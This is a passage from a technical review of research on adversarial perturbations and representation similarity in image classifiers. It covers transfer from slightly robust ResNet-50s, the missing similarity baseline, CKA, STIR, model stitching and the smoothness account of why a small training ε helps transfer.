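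The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. All ten destinations peak at an ε of 0.03 or 0.05, which corresponds to roughly 0.2 to 0.35 on a 224-pixel image if the average change per colour value is the same. ViT rises from 0.269 to 0.375, while CLIP rises only from 0.768 to 0.773. At an ε of 1, every destination has a lower value than with the standard source.

### The missing baseline

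These figures lack a baseline for the similarity of unaltered pairs. Images of a lighthouse and a dog may already have a similarity well above zero in a given network, and only the increase over that level is due to the perturbation.

*Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that the average cosine similarity between pairs of representations is often well above 0, because the representations occupy a narrow cone. The effect appears even in networks with random weights and with random noise as input. A simple calculation shows how it arises. Suppose that each representation is the sum of a part $m$ that is the same for all images and a part $v$ specific to the image. If the specific parts all have the same length and are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other, two unrelated images have a similarity of

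$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \|v\|^2}.$$

When the common part is as long as the specific part, this equals 0.5, even though the two images have nothing specific in common. Many convolutional networks set negative values to zero just before the representation layer, which makes every unit's average positive and so creates a common part. The baseline probably differs a lot between architectures, so comparing DenseNet121's 0.672 with ViT's 0.066 makes little sense.

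The table puts an upper limit on the baseline for some networks. If moving an image towards a target on the source doesn't, on average, move it away from the target on the destination, then the baseline can't exceed the lowest value in each row, which is 0.271 for NASNetLarge. On this assumption, the standard source raised the similarity on NASNetLarge by at least 0.085, and the best source by at least 0.27.

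For CLIP, the lowest value is 0.529, from the standard source itself, so the limit is of little use. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) attributes CLIP's narrow cone to its image representations forming an ellipsoid shifted away from the origin. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average similarity of around 0.3 between images and between captions in MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The figure could differ for ImageNet photographs or for another version of CLIP.

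The next table gives the share of the distance between the baseline and 1 that each source would have covered under two assumed baselines.

| Assumed similarity of unaltered pairs in CLIP | Standard source (0.529) | Source with ε = 1 (0.613) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 23% |

A standard ResNet-50 would transfer its representations to CLIP nearly as well as the robust one if the baseline similarity were 0.3, but would transfer almost nothing, as Springer and colleagues suppose, if it were 0.5. The problem is worse on CIFAR-10, where all the values lie between 0.755 and 0.773 and could be almost entirely baseline. Subtracting the average representation before computing similarities would help, because *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* found that this brings the average similarity of CLIP's representations to zero.

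The better evidence for CLIP is therefore the clustering by target and the class-transfer rate, which has a known chance level.

### The argument for shared features

Springer and colleagues conclude that a task has features useful to every tested network, and that training with a small ε is a way to learn them. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. If images matched on a source network also look alike to a destination network, the features of the two networks overlap.
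2. Images matched on a slightly robust network look alike to every tested standard network, so its features overlap with those of each of them.
3. These networks differ in architecture and in objective, so the features they have in common are probably features that are useful for the task.
4. Other standard networks will have learned such features too, so researchers can study one slightly robust network to find properties of all standard networks.

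Transfer does not by itself show that networks share features. If a source network's representation layer simply copied the pixels, an image matched to the target on that source would be the target itself. Every destination network would then represent the two identically, even though the source had learned nothing. The limit of 16 grey levels rules out a perfect copy but not a faint one. Terzi and colleagues found that a robust network's representation preserves much of the image, so matching on it may add a faint likeness of the target, to which any competent network would respond. Springer and colleagues could have measured this effect by overlaying each target faintly on each starting image, within the same limit and without a source network. Later researchers also proposed that robust sources transfer well because they are smoother functions, whatever their features.

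Low similarity is also ambiguous. A destination network might have all of the source's features plus an equal number of others. The altered image would then match the target on half of the destination's features and the starting image on the rest, so the similarity would be only moderate even though the destination has every one of the source's features.

### Standard networks compared with one another

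In 2021, Springer and colleagues argue that studying a slightly robust network reveals features of standard networks in general, while studying one standard network reveals little about most others. They conclude that standard networks, even ones with similar convolutional architectures, don't necessarily have many features in common, and that different networks are therefore prone to different kinds of errors.

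The representation experiment tested slightly robust networks only as sources. It compared how well two kinds of source work on standard destinations, but did not test whether images matched on a standard network also have similar representations in a slightly robust one. The robust destinations in the class-transfer tests had an ε of 3, well above the slight range.

The conclusion about standard networks is in some tension with the 2019 explanation of transfer by Ilyas and colleagues, who held that any two networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features. They had good evidence that such features are properties of the data. Networks trained only on their relabelled images scored 44% (next class) and 55% (random class) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately built test set that differs somewhat from the original. However, even if these features are available to every network, some networks may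 not use them.

Whether networks use the same signals depends on how training distributes weight. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, the simplest loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big],$$

where $w_f$ is the weight on feature $f$. Its gradient with respect to $w_f$ is $-\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, which is minus the feature's usefulness. Gradient descent therefore increases the weights of equally useful features at the same rate, whether or not they are fragile, and two networks with the same features available would end up using them alike.

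The losses used in practice flatten out once a network classifies an image correctly with confidence. A network that has learned enough useful features then receives little gradient for learning others, an effect called gradient starvation. In their February paper, Springer and colleagues mentioned this effect as a possible reason why networks fail to learn robust features when fragile ones suffice. It would also help explain why one standard network might learn to recognize a dog by its nose and another by its ears.

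Springer and colleagues suggest that perturbations from a standard source transfer at all because standard networks share a small number of highly vulnerable features. This is compatible with much of the 2019 evidence, which didn't measure how many features any two networks share, so the disagreement is about that number. DenseNet121's results suggest that some pairs of standard networks have a good deal in common. The table doesn't include a second standard ResNet-50 as a destination, so it doesn't show how similar two standard networks with the same architecture could be.

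The 2021 account also has an internal difficulty. If slightly robust networks have learned a large set of features that all standard networks use, then any two standard networks must share at least those features. Yet Springer and colleagues find little overlap between many standard networks.

### An illustration with 100 cues

An invented example shows one way out of this difficulty, though it doesn't model any trained network. Suppose a picture contains 100 cues, each equal to +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Any one cue is enough to tell cats from dogs, and a perturbation can change each cue separately. Network A uses cues 1 to 10 and network B uses cues 11 to 20, each with equal weights. A third, "spread" network gives equal weight to all 100.

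To compare the networks fairly, we scale each one's weights so that their squares add up to 1. A and B then each have ten weights of $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.316, and the spread network has 100 weights of 0.1. A network's score is the weighted sum of its cues, and a positive score means "cat".

The most damaging perturbation of length $L$ changes the cues in proportion to the attacked network's weights, and lowers that network's score for a cat by $L$. It lowers another network's score by $L$ times the dot product of the two lists of weights:

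$$w_A \cdot w_B = 0, \qquad w_{\text{spread}} \cdot w_A = 10 \times 0.1 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32.$$

A perturbation made on A does not affect B, but one made on the spread network affects both A and B about 32% as much as a direct attack does.

The dot product is the same in both directions, so a perturbation made on A also moves the spread network's score 32% as far as a direct attack would. The asymmetry appears only in the decisions. The next table shows the scores for a picture of a cat when $L = 10$, which is just enough to bring the spread network's score to zero.

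| Network | Unaltered | Perturbation made on A | Perturbation made on the spread network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.16 | −6.84 | 0 |
| B | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Spread | 10 | 6.84 | 0 |

A slightly longer perturbation made on the spread network would make all three networks output "dog", while the one made on A fools only A. However, a direct attack on A needs a length of only about 3.2, so at a length of 4 the perturbation made on A would still fool A, and the one made on the spread network would fool none of the three. This fits the finding that slightly robust sources help less when the attack budget is small.

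Adversarial training in the $\ell_2$ norm favours the spread network. As with a single linear feature, the worst change of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the correct score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Suppose the weights must add up to 1, so that every network gives an unaltered cat the same score. Ten weights of 0.1 have a length $\|w\|_2$ of 0.32, while 100 weights of 0.01 have a length of 0.1, so spreading the weight reduces the drop in score by more than two-thirds. The two solutions are equally good without an adversary, so even a very small $\varepsilon$ can lead training to the spread one.

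Weight decay, a common part of standard training, has the same effect here. It adds a penalty proportional to $\|w\|_2^2$, which for a fixed total weight is also smallest when all 100 cues have equal weight. Even without the penalty, a linear network trained by gradient descent from zero would weight all the cues equally, since they all produce the same gradient. The example therefore assumes, without explaining why, that ordinary networks end up using ten cues each.

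In a deep network the two penalties are not equivalent. Weight decay penalises the weights in every layer, while adversarial training penalises the network's response to pixel changes. Terzi and colleagues saw the weights shrink only for ε above 1, so training with a small ε is probably not just a stronger form of weight decay. Testing standard source models trained with different amounts of weight decay would check this directly.

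In this example, A and B share no cues, so no cue is common to all three networks. Perturbations made on the spread network affect both A and B because it shares some of its cues with A and others with B. This would resolve the internal difficulty, but it would also undermine the conclusion that some features are useful to every tested network, since perturbations can transfer from one source to every destination without a feature they all share.

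Another possibility is that all standard networks share a common core of features, and each also has fragile features of its own. Attacks on a standard source would exploit its fragile features first and so transfer poorly. Slight adversarial training would suppress the fragile features and leave the core. The 2021 results fit both accounts, but matching only some of the source's units at a time could distinguish them. The same units should matter for every destination if there is a common core, whereas different units should matter if each destination shares a different part of the source's features.

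### From the tested networks to every network

Networks can share a feature that isn't useful for the task. For example, they might all respond to overall brightness even if it predicted nothing. Class transfer partly addresses this, because perturbations that move a destination network to a chosen class must affect features that matter for its decisions. Some shared features could also be peculiar to ImageNet, since the source and nine of the ten destinations learned from it. CLIP is the exception, so the lack of a baseline for it is a serious limitation.

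Springer and colleagues make claims of varying breadth across their papers. In February, they described robust features as "more universal than" non-robust ones. A workshop paper later that year, *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), makes the broadest claims. It describes features that tend to overlap with those of "all other networks trained on the same dataset", and adds that one slightly robust network may offer insight into "every non-robust neural network trained on the same distribution".

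The abstract of the longer 2021 paper doesn't mention universal features. The paper's results section limits the claim to the tested standard networks and to the representation layer, and its conclusion says that the features are useful to "every tested neural network". The next sentence drops that limit and says that discoveries about one slightly robust network should be "applicable across all non-robust networks". The paper also changes the scope from networks trained on the same dataset to networks trained for a given task. CLIP wasn't trained on the same dataset as the other networks, and it shares their task only if matching pictures to captions counts as labelling them.

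Moving from "every tested" to "every" means generalising from a small sample. Even if the ten destination networks had been drawn at random from all standard networks, ten successes would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about a quarter of standard networks being exceptions. The ten were not drawn at random, and eight of them were well-known convolutional networks with published weights.

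The sources were even less varied, since all were ResNet-50s. Awad and colleagues later collected 36 convolutional and transformer architectures and concluded that robust features may create vulnerabilities common to many architectures. But they counted errors and did not compare representations, so their study can't show whether a slightly robust network of another architecture would learn the same features as the ResNet-50.

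Even if the generalisation holds, a researcher using one network to represent all the others would have to choose an ε. NASNetLarge's similarity to the source network is 0.541 at ε = 0.1 and 0.437 at ε = 1, while CLIP's is 0.585 and 0.613, so the best choice differs between destination networks. Springer and colleagues also left open whether earlier layers share features. And a slightly robust network can reveal only the features a standard network shares with it, so studying it would not reveal the fragile features that adversarial training removes.

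## 2022 to 2024: measuring how similar robust networks are

The cosine similarities from 2021 are hard to interpret without a baseline, because all of a network's representations may share a common part. Most later comparisons use centred kernel alignment (CKA), a 2019 measure that removes the common part first. In 2022 a group that included Springer and Kenyon combined CKA with representation inversion and concluded that robust networks of different architectures learn similar representations. Several other groups measured the similarity of the same networks in other ways.

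Their results bear on two claims: that robust networks resemble each other, and that a slightly robust network resembles standard ones. Neither claim implies the other. For example, robust networks could all learn the same features while standard networks learn different ones. The 2021 argument depends on the second claim.

### Centred kernel alignment

Suppose two networks process the same images. Write the representations of one network as a matrix $X$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and those of the other as $Y$. Then subtract each column's average from that column, so that every unit has mean zero. The linear form of CKA is

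$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ measures how strongly a unit of one network varies together with a unit of the other. The numerator adds up the squares of these numbers over all pairs of units, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

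CKA doesn't change when a network's representations are rotated or rescaled, and it can compare networks with different numbers of units. If one network detects faces with a single unit and another with two identical units, their CKA is 1. CKA therefore avoids the difficulty Li and colleagues had when they paired units one by one.

In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, Jones (2022) explains the measure's main weakness with two imaginary networks. One has a unit that responds to cats' ears, and the other has a unit that responds to cats' tails. The next table shows how these units respond to four images, with a 1 where the unit responds.

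| Images | Ear unit | Tail unit | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two whole cats, two birds | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| The same, but one cat's tail is hidden | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| A whole cat, a cat without a tail, a bird with a cat's tail, a bird | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

In the second row, centring turns the ear unit's values into ½, ½, −½, −½ and the tail unit's into ¾, −¼, −¼, −¼. The products of the paired values sum to ½, and the squares sum to 1 for the ear unit and ¾ for the tail unit, so CKA is (½)² / (1 × ¾), or about 0.33.

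The units detect different things in all three rows. CKA is high in the first row only because whole cats have both ears and tails, as most cats in ordinary photographs do. Olah and colleagues had raised the same objection to correlations between units.

CKA can also be too low. Suppose one network has only the ear unit, while another has the ear unit and a second unit that varies independently of it. The larger network contains everything in the smaller one, but CKA is 0.71 if its two units vary equally strongly, and only 0.11 if the second unit varies three times as strongly as the ear unit. Since CKA is symmetric, it also doesn't show which network has the additional feature.

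### Nine architectures and the modified universality hypothesis

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, used representation inversion to separate features that normally occur together. They took pairs of images from different classes and ran the inversion for 2,000 steps. For example, if the network recognises cats by their tails, a toucan seed with a cat target should gain a tail but no ears, because ears would not bring its representation closer to the cat's. They then computed CKA on the altered images between the network used for the inversion and another network. An ear detector in the other network would not respond to the altered toucan.

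On ordinary ImageNet validation images, CKA averaged 0.67 across pairs drawn from nine architectures. It was much lower on the inverted images, so much of the similarity that CKA usually measures between standard networks seems to come from co-occurring features.

As an architecture's robustness increased, however, so did its similarity to every other architecture, whether or not the other network was robust. Jones and colleagues inferred that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. They called this the modified universality hypothesis. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, quote its scope as "regardless of exact training conditions", which covers architecture, random initial weights and learning parameters. (Their own later tests on other datasets gave less consistent results.)

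The proposed reason is that robustness restricts which functions a network can learn. Many combinations of fragile and robust signals can classify ordinary photographs, but far fewer still work when an adversary may alter every photograph. This restriction could make networks more alike without making them more informative. For example, if ε is enormous, a network can do no better than give the same output for every image, so networks trained this way would be alike but uninformative.

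Similarity kept rising with robustness, whereas in the 2021 results it peaked at a small ε. One likely reason is that the 2021 search had a limit of 16 grey levels per colour value. The code that Jones published with his explanation sets the limit too high to have any practical effect.

The seed image complicates both main findings, as it did the February 2021 findings. Inverting a standard network leaves the toucan seed almost intact, which lowers CKA between standard networks by an unknown amount. Part of the rise in CKA with robustness may come from the inversion overwriting more of the seed.

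### Robust networks compared with each other

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a similar measure independently and started from random pixels instead of photographs, so no competing object was present. For a set of images $X$, they searched for altered images $X'$ that a reference network $m_1$ represents almost identically. They then asked whether another network, $m_2$, also represents $X$ and $X'$ alike:

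$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big).$$

The average is over $k$ repetitions. STIR stands for Similarity Through Inverted Representations. Different images that produce the same representation in a network are also called model metamers, and Jenelle Feather and colleagues had used them to compare networks with human perception.

STIR depends on which network serves as the reference. Suppose again that one network detects ears and tails while another detects only ears. If the first network is the reference, any alteration it doesn't detect must preserve both features, so the ears-only network won't detect it either, and STIR is 1. If the ears-only network is the reference, an alteration it doesn't detect may add or remove a tail. If tails then appear at random and vary as much as ears do, STIR falls to 0.5.

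Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, some in the standard way and some adversarially with an $\ell_2$ ε of 1. They used 1,000 training images and averaged over five runs. "Same prediction" in the table is how often the two networks gave an altered image the same label.

| Images made on | Tested on | STIR | Same prediction | CKA on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Another standard network | 0.56–0.61 | 35–52% | 0.97 |
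| Robust network | Another robust network | 0.93–0.94 | 89–90% | 0.94 |
| Robust network | Standard network | 0.51 | 56% | 0.54 |
| Standard network | Robust network | 0.41 | 14% | 0.54 |

Two robust networks are much more alike than two standard ones on the altered images, but slightly less alike on ordinary images. Robust networks' insensitivity to small changes doesn't fully explain their greater similarity on the altered images, since a robust network's STIR is only 0.41 when the images come from a standard network.

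Nanda and colleagues found that adversarial training led to high shared invariance among two ResNets and two VGG networks, even between the two families. It also substantially raised shared invariance between a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100.

However, similarity depended a good deal on the training method. Nanda and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES and MART, two methods whose loss functions balance accuracy against robustness. The three networks had similar accuracy and robustness, yet STIR between networks trained by different methods was mostly around 0.5. Networks with similar robustness therefore seem able to learn different features. This counts against the broadest form of the modified universality hypothesis, since a different loss function is a different training condition.

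Nanda and colleagues also made the test harder by searching for images whose representation stays the same in the reference network but changes as much as possible in the tested network. STIR then fell to 0.10 or less for every pairing, including pairings of two robust networks. They consider this measure too pessimistic to be useful for comparing networks. But networks with identical features would pass this harder test, so the result shows that even two robust networks of the same architecture are far from interchangeable.

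Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, compared how networks respond to slight changes in a single image. They made 19 changes, such as adjusting the brightness or rotating the image, and measured the direction in which each one moved a layer's output. Their "frame CKA" applies the CKA formula to these 19 directions instead of to a collection of images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with an ε of 5 was more similar to one trained with an ε of 3 than to one trained with an ε of 0.1.

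Kvinge and colleagues describe this as similarity between architectures increasing with robustness, but all the networks compared were ResNet-50s. An ε of 3 is also much closer to 5 than 0.1 is, so the result could simply mean that networks trained with similar values of ε are similar. Comparing two separately trained networks at each ε would distinguish between these explanations.

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) provides broader support. It reports that networks trained to withstand different but related kinds of perturbation, such as changes measured in different norms, have similar representations. The comparisons mainly use CKA on ordinary and perturbed images, and CKA doesn't remove the effect of co-occurring features.

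### Joining two networks

Representations can also be compared by use: if one network's later layers can work with another network's earlier layers, the two are compatible. This is called model stitching. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, cut two trained networks, $f$ and $g$, after layer $l$ and joined the front of one to the end of the other:

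$$g_{>l} \circ T \circ f_{\le l}.$$

Here $T$ is a simple map that multiplies the values at each image position by a matrix and adds constants. Training changes only $T$ and leaves both halves fixed. If the joined network classifies well, the end network can use what the front network computes.

Their main experiments used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, including two robust networks that other groups had trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. When they trained $T$ for ordinary accuracy, every combination of robust and standard networks worked, wherever they cut the networks. The joined network's accuracy was either between those of the two original networks or higher than both.

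The joined network often lost its robustness, but this alone does not show that the features are incompatible. When Balogh and Jelasity cut a robust network and rejoined the two parts with $T$, accuracy rose at almost every layer and robustness could drop sharply, even though the features on both sides matched perfectly. They therefore also trained $T$ adversarially. Two robust networks could then be joined without losing accuracy or robustness, which supports the claim that robust networks resemble each other.

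Joining a robust network to a standard one generally left no meaningful robustness. The clearest exception was the front of a robust network joined to the end of a standard one, with the join close to the output. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the last layers of any good classifier have sorted images into clusters by class, so a simple map can match one network's clusters to another's. They support this by showing that networks trained for different tasks can also be joined in the last layers.

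This is a problem for most of the comparisons described so far, because they use the representation layer. If two networks each mapped every image of a class to one point, with all ten CIFAR-10 points equally far apart, their CKA on ordinary images would be 1 whatever features they used to recognise the classes. Real clusters are less tidy, but this may partly explain why two standard CIFAR-10 networks reached 0.97. Jones and colleagues also joined robust networks, but only at the representation layer, where a good match is easiest to obtain.

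### Robust networks compared with standard ones

Evidence that robust networks resemble standard ones is much weaker. In the STIR measurements, a standard network shared fewer invariances with a robust network (0.51) than with another standard one (0.56–0.61). However, its predictions agreed with the robust network's on 56% of the altered images, compared with 35–52% for two standard networks.

Cianfarani and colleagues compared robust and standard networks directly on ordinary images and found very low CKA across their layers. They used Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNette and ImageWoof, both subsets of ImageNet. The low values are surprising because features that occur together should have inflated them. But a few strongly varying features that only one network has can make CKA low even when the networks share many others, as in the example where it fell to 0.11.

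All these robust networks were trained with a much larger ε than the "slightly robust" ones. To make the training bounds comparable, the table converts each one to the $\ell_2$ length of a perturbation with the same average change per colour value on a 224-pixel image.

| Comparison | Training bound | $\ell_2$ equivalent at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 in $\ell_2$ | 7 |
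| Cianfarani and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | up to 12 |
| Cianfarani and colleagues, ImageNette and ImageWoof | 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | up to 6 |

The slight range of ε ends at about 1, so these results don't contradict the 2021 claim. The STIR values agree with it, since Springer and colleagues also found that a CIFAR-10 source with an ε of 1 did worse than a standard one. Strongly robust networks can thus resemble each other closely but resemble standard networks less than standard networks resemble each other.

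Nanda and colleagues also trained a somewhat less robust network, using one step instead of ten to find each adversarial example during training. Its accuracy under attack was 34.6%, compared with 51.5% for the usual robust network. Images made on it gave a STIR of 0.52 on a standard network, almost the same as before. CKA on ordinary images rose from 0.56 to 0.64, which fits the idea that less robust networks are closer to standard ones. But both networks were trained with an ε of 1, so this comparison still provides little evidence about small ε.

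Jones and colleagues are the exception, since they varied the robustness of one network and compared it with both robust and non-robust networks. They found that robust networks of any architecture overlap with many non-robust ones, but not equally in both directions, which they call "asymmetric overlap". The STIR scores show a similar asymmetry, at 0.51 for images made on the robust network and 0.41 for images made on the standard one. The gap in predictions is much wider, at 56% against 14%.

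This is the pattern to expect if a standard network has many of a robust network's features plus fragile ones of its own. An image made on the robust network preserves the shared features, so a standard network can still classify it fairly often, but one made on the standard network may preserve mainly the fragile features, which a robust network doesn't use. Jones and colleagues take the asymmetry to mean that the two kinds of network have highly entangled features, in line with Springer and colleagues' earlier hypothesis.

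Jones also suggests that studying one robust network could give insight into "every other neural network". The modified universality hypothesis concerns only robust networks, so it supports this suggestion only if robust networks also overlap substantially with standard ones.

### Comparing standard networks by attack transfer

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study of how architecture affects similarity between networks without adversarial training. It compared 69 ImageNet classifiers by making untargeted perturbations on each and testing them on the others. It included only networks with accuracies between 79% and 83% and excluded those with unusual training, so that differences would mainly reflect architecture. The attacks used 5,000 validation images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

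For each pair, they considered only images that both networks classify correctly. If $p_{A\to B}$ is the percentage of perturbations made on $A$ that fool $B$, their similarity score is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log\left(\frac{p_{A\to B} + p_{B\to A}}{2}\right),$$

with a small minimum value inside the logarithm in case nothing transfers.

The scores divided the networks into ten clusters. Of 13 design choices, the basic type of network (such as convolutional or transformer) best predicted how similar two networks were. The design of the first layer also mattered. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, fell into the same cluster as the Swin-T transformer, and both begin by dividing the image into small patches.

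ResNet-50 shared a cluster with its revised version, ResNet-V2-50, although in the 2021 tests ResNet-V2-50 was the convolutional network least affected by perturbations from a standard ResNet-50. The 2021 perturbations were targeted and the later ones were not, and the two studies used different trained copies of the networks. How similar two networks appear can therefore depend on the test as well as on their design.

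*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that adversarial examples transfer more easily between vision models with more similar representations. It also finds that models become more alike when their training data or tasks overlap more. In most of the comparisons above, the networks learned from the same images and labels, which may explain some of their similarity.

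The scores of Hwang and colleagues are less suitable for comparing robust networks with standard ones. The scores depend on the attack being strong enough to fool the network it was made on, and Hwang and colleagues caution that it may not be for adversarially trained networks. Each score also averages transfer in both directions, so a pair of networks in which 80% of perturbations transfer one way and 20% the other gets the same score as a pair with 50% both ways. This would hide the asymmetry that Jones and colleagues found.

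## From 2023: why a small ε works better than none or a large one

Perturbations made on a slightly robust network transfer better than those made on a standard network or a very robust one. In 2021 Springer and colleagues attributed this to the features each network uses. A rival explanation from 2023 is that the difference comes from the shape of the source network's loss. If this is right, good transfer is weaker evidence that networks share features.

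### Features kept and features discarded

Springer and colleagues argue that transfer rises at small ε because the source shares features with the destinations, and falls at large ε because the source has learned to ignore fragile features. Their explanation of the fall is only a hypothesis, because the 2021 experiments measured transfer but did not examine which features each network had dropped.

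Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a simple model in which a growing ε discards features in this way. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong cue and $d$ weak cues. The strong cue equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak cue has mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small, so one alone predicts $y$ poorly. Their average is much more reliable because its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{d}$.

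Suppose there are 10,000 weak cues with $\eta = 0.03$. For an input with label +1, their average is about 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses only its sign is right more than 99% of the time. If an adversary lowers every cue by $2\eta = 0.06$, the average moves to about −0.03, and the classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong cue, whose values are 1 and −1.

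A weak cue stops being useful before the shift reaches $2\eta$. If cue $i$ has average strength $\eta_i$ and a positive weight $w_i$, its average contribution to the correct answer under a shift of size ε is

$$w_i(\eta_i - \varepsilon).$$

Any cue with $\eta_i$ below ε does more harm than good, so raising ε removes stronger cues as well. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar threshold in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a certain level.

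Discarding cues lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with error rate $\kappa$ on these inputs has an accuracy of at most $\kappa\,p/(1-p)$ under an attack of size $2\eta$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under one. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is 95% accurate with or without the attack, and adversarial training finds this classifier in their model. More data would not remove this trade-off. In real networks, they found that adversarial training could raise accuracy on unaltered images when training images were scarce, but lowered it on the full datasets.

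The model explains why transfer falls at large ε but not why it rises at small ε. All standard classifiers in the model use the same weak cues, so a perturbation made on one already fools the others, as Tsipras and colleagues point out. For transfer to rise, the most fragile cues would have to differ between networks.

Chance could produce such differences. Tsipras and colleagues note that noise in a finite training set can produce brittle features. With 10,000 training images, a cue unrelated to the label typically appears to have a strength of about 0.01. An ε of 0.02 would discard about 95% of these chance cues and keep about 84% of the real ones with strength 0.03. An ε of 0.05 would discard about 98% of those real cues as well. Transfer would then peak at a small ε, but only between networks trained on different images. Nearly all the networks in the 2021 tests were trained on the same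 ImageNet training set, so any differences must come mainly from other sources, such as architecture or random initial weights.

The model's second limit is that it bounds the change to each cue separately, as the $\ell_\infty$ norm does, whereas the slightly robust networks were trained with $\ell_2$. Reversing all 10,000 weak cues takes an $\ell_2$ change of length 6, but reversing the strong cue takes only 2, so in $\ell_2$ the weak cues together are the more robust signal. The Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues is a better guide for $\ell_2$. In that example, adversarial training discounts fragile signals gradually instead of dropping them at a threshold.

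### Smoothness and gradient similarity

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang and colleagues explain the peak by two properties of the networks' losses. One is the smoothness of the source network $F$, which they measure by

$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\, \ell_F(x,y)\big)\big].$$

Here $\nabla_x^2\,\ell_F$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its dominant eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, measures how quickly the gradient changes in the direction where the loss curves most. A smaller $\sigma_F$ means a smoother network.

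The other property is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the source and of the destination $G$ at the same image:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

A short step along the source's gradient raises the destination's loss $S$ times as much as an equally long step along the destination's own gradient. Gradient similarity therefore describes how useful the search's initial direction is. The gradients change over a longer distance, and smoothness limits how fast they change, so it helps determine how long that direction stays useful.

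Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the source smoother. The adversarial loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest rise that a permitted perturbation can cause. If the image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the slope there is zero and this rise is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y)-\ell(x,y) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}.$$

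If the loss is at a local minimum with respect to the input, adversarial training penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with ε. This is a strong assumption. Where the gradient isn't zero and ε is small, the increase in loss is closer to $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2$, so adversarial training with a small ε mainly penalises the size of the gradient.

They tested the argument on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with seven values of ε from 0.01 to 1, and on ResNet-50s trained on ImageNette with seven values from 0.05 to 5. On both datasets, smoothness improved quickly at small ε and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to the destinations declined gradually. They infer that transfer rises as long as the gains in smoothness outweigh the loss of similarity, and falls once there is little smoothness left to gain.

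### What the bound on transfer can say

The theory behind this inference comes from *TRS* (2021), which derived lower and upper bounds on transfer in order to build groups of networks that resist it. Zhang and colleagues adapted the lower bound. Let $B$ be the attack budget in $\ell_2$, $\alpha$ the largest share of perturbations that fail to fool the source, $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ the two networks' error rates on unaltered images, and $S_{\min}$ the lowest gradient similarity over all images. For untargeted perturbations, their proof gives

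$$P \ge 1-\gamma_F-\gamma_G-\alpha-\frac{B(1+\alpha)-(1-\alpha)\big(c_F-B\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}\big)}{B-c_G},$$

where $P$ is the probability that both networks classify the unaltered image correctly and the altered one wrongly.

The error rates and $\alpha$ lower the bound because this definition of transfer requires the models to be correct before the attack and the source model to be fooled by it. The square root is the distance between the unit vectors along the two gradients. It is 0 when the gradients point the same way and about 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

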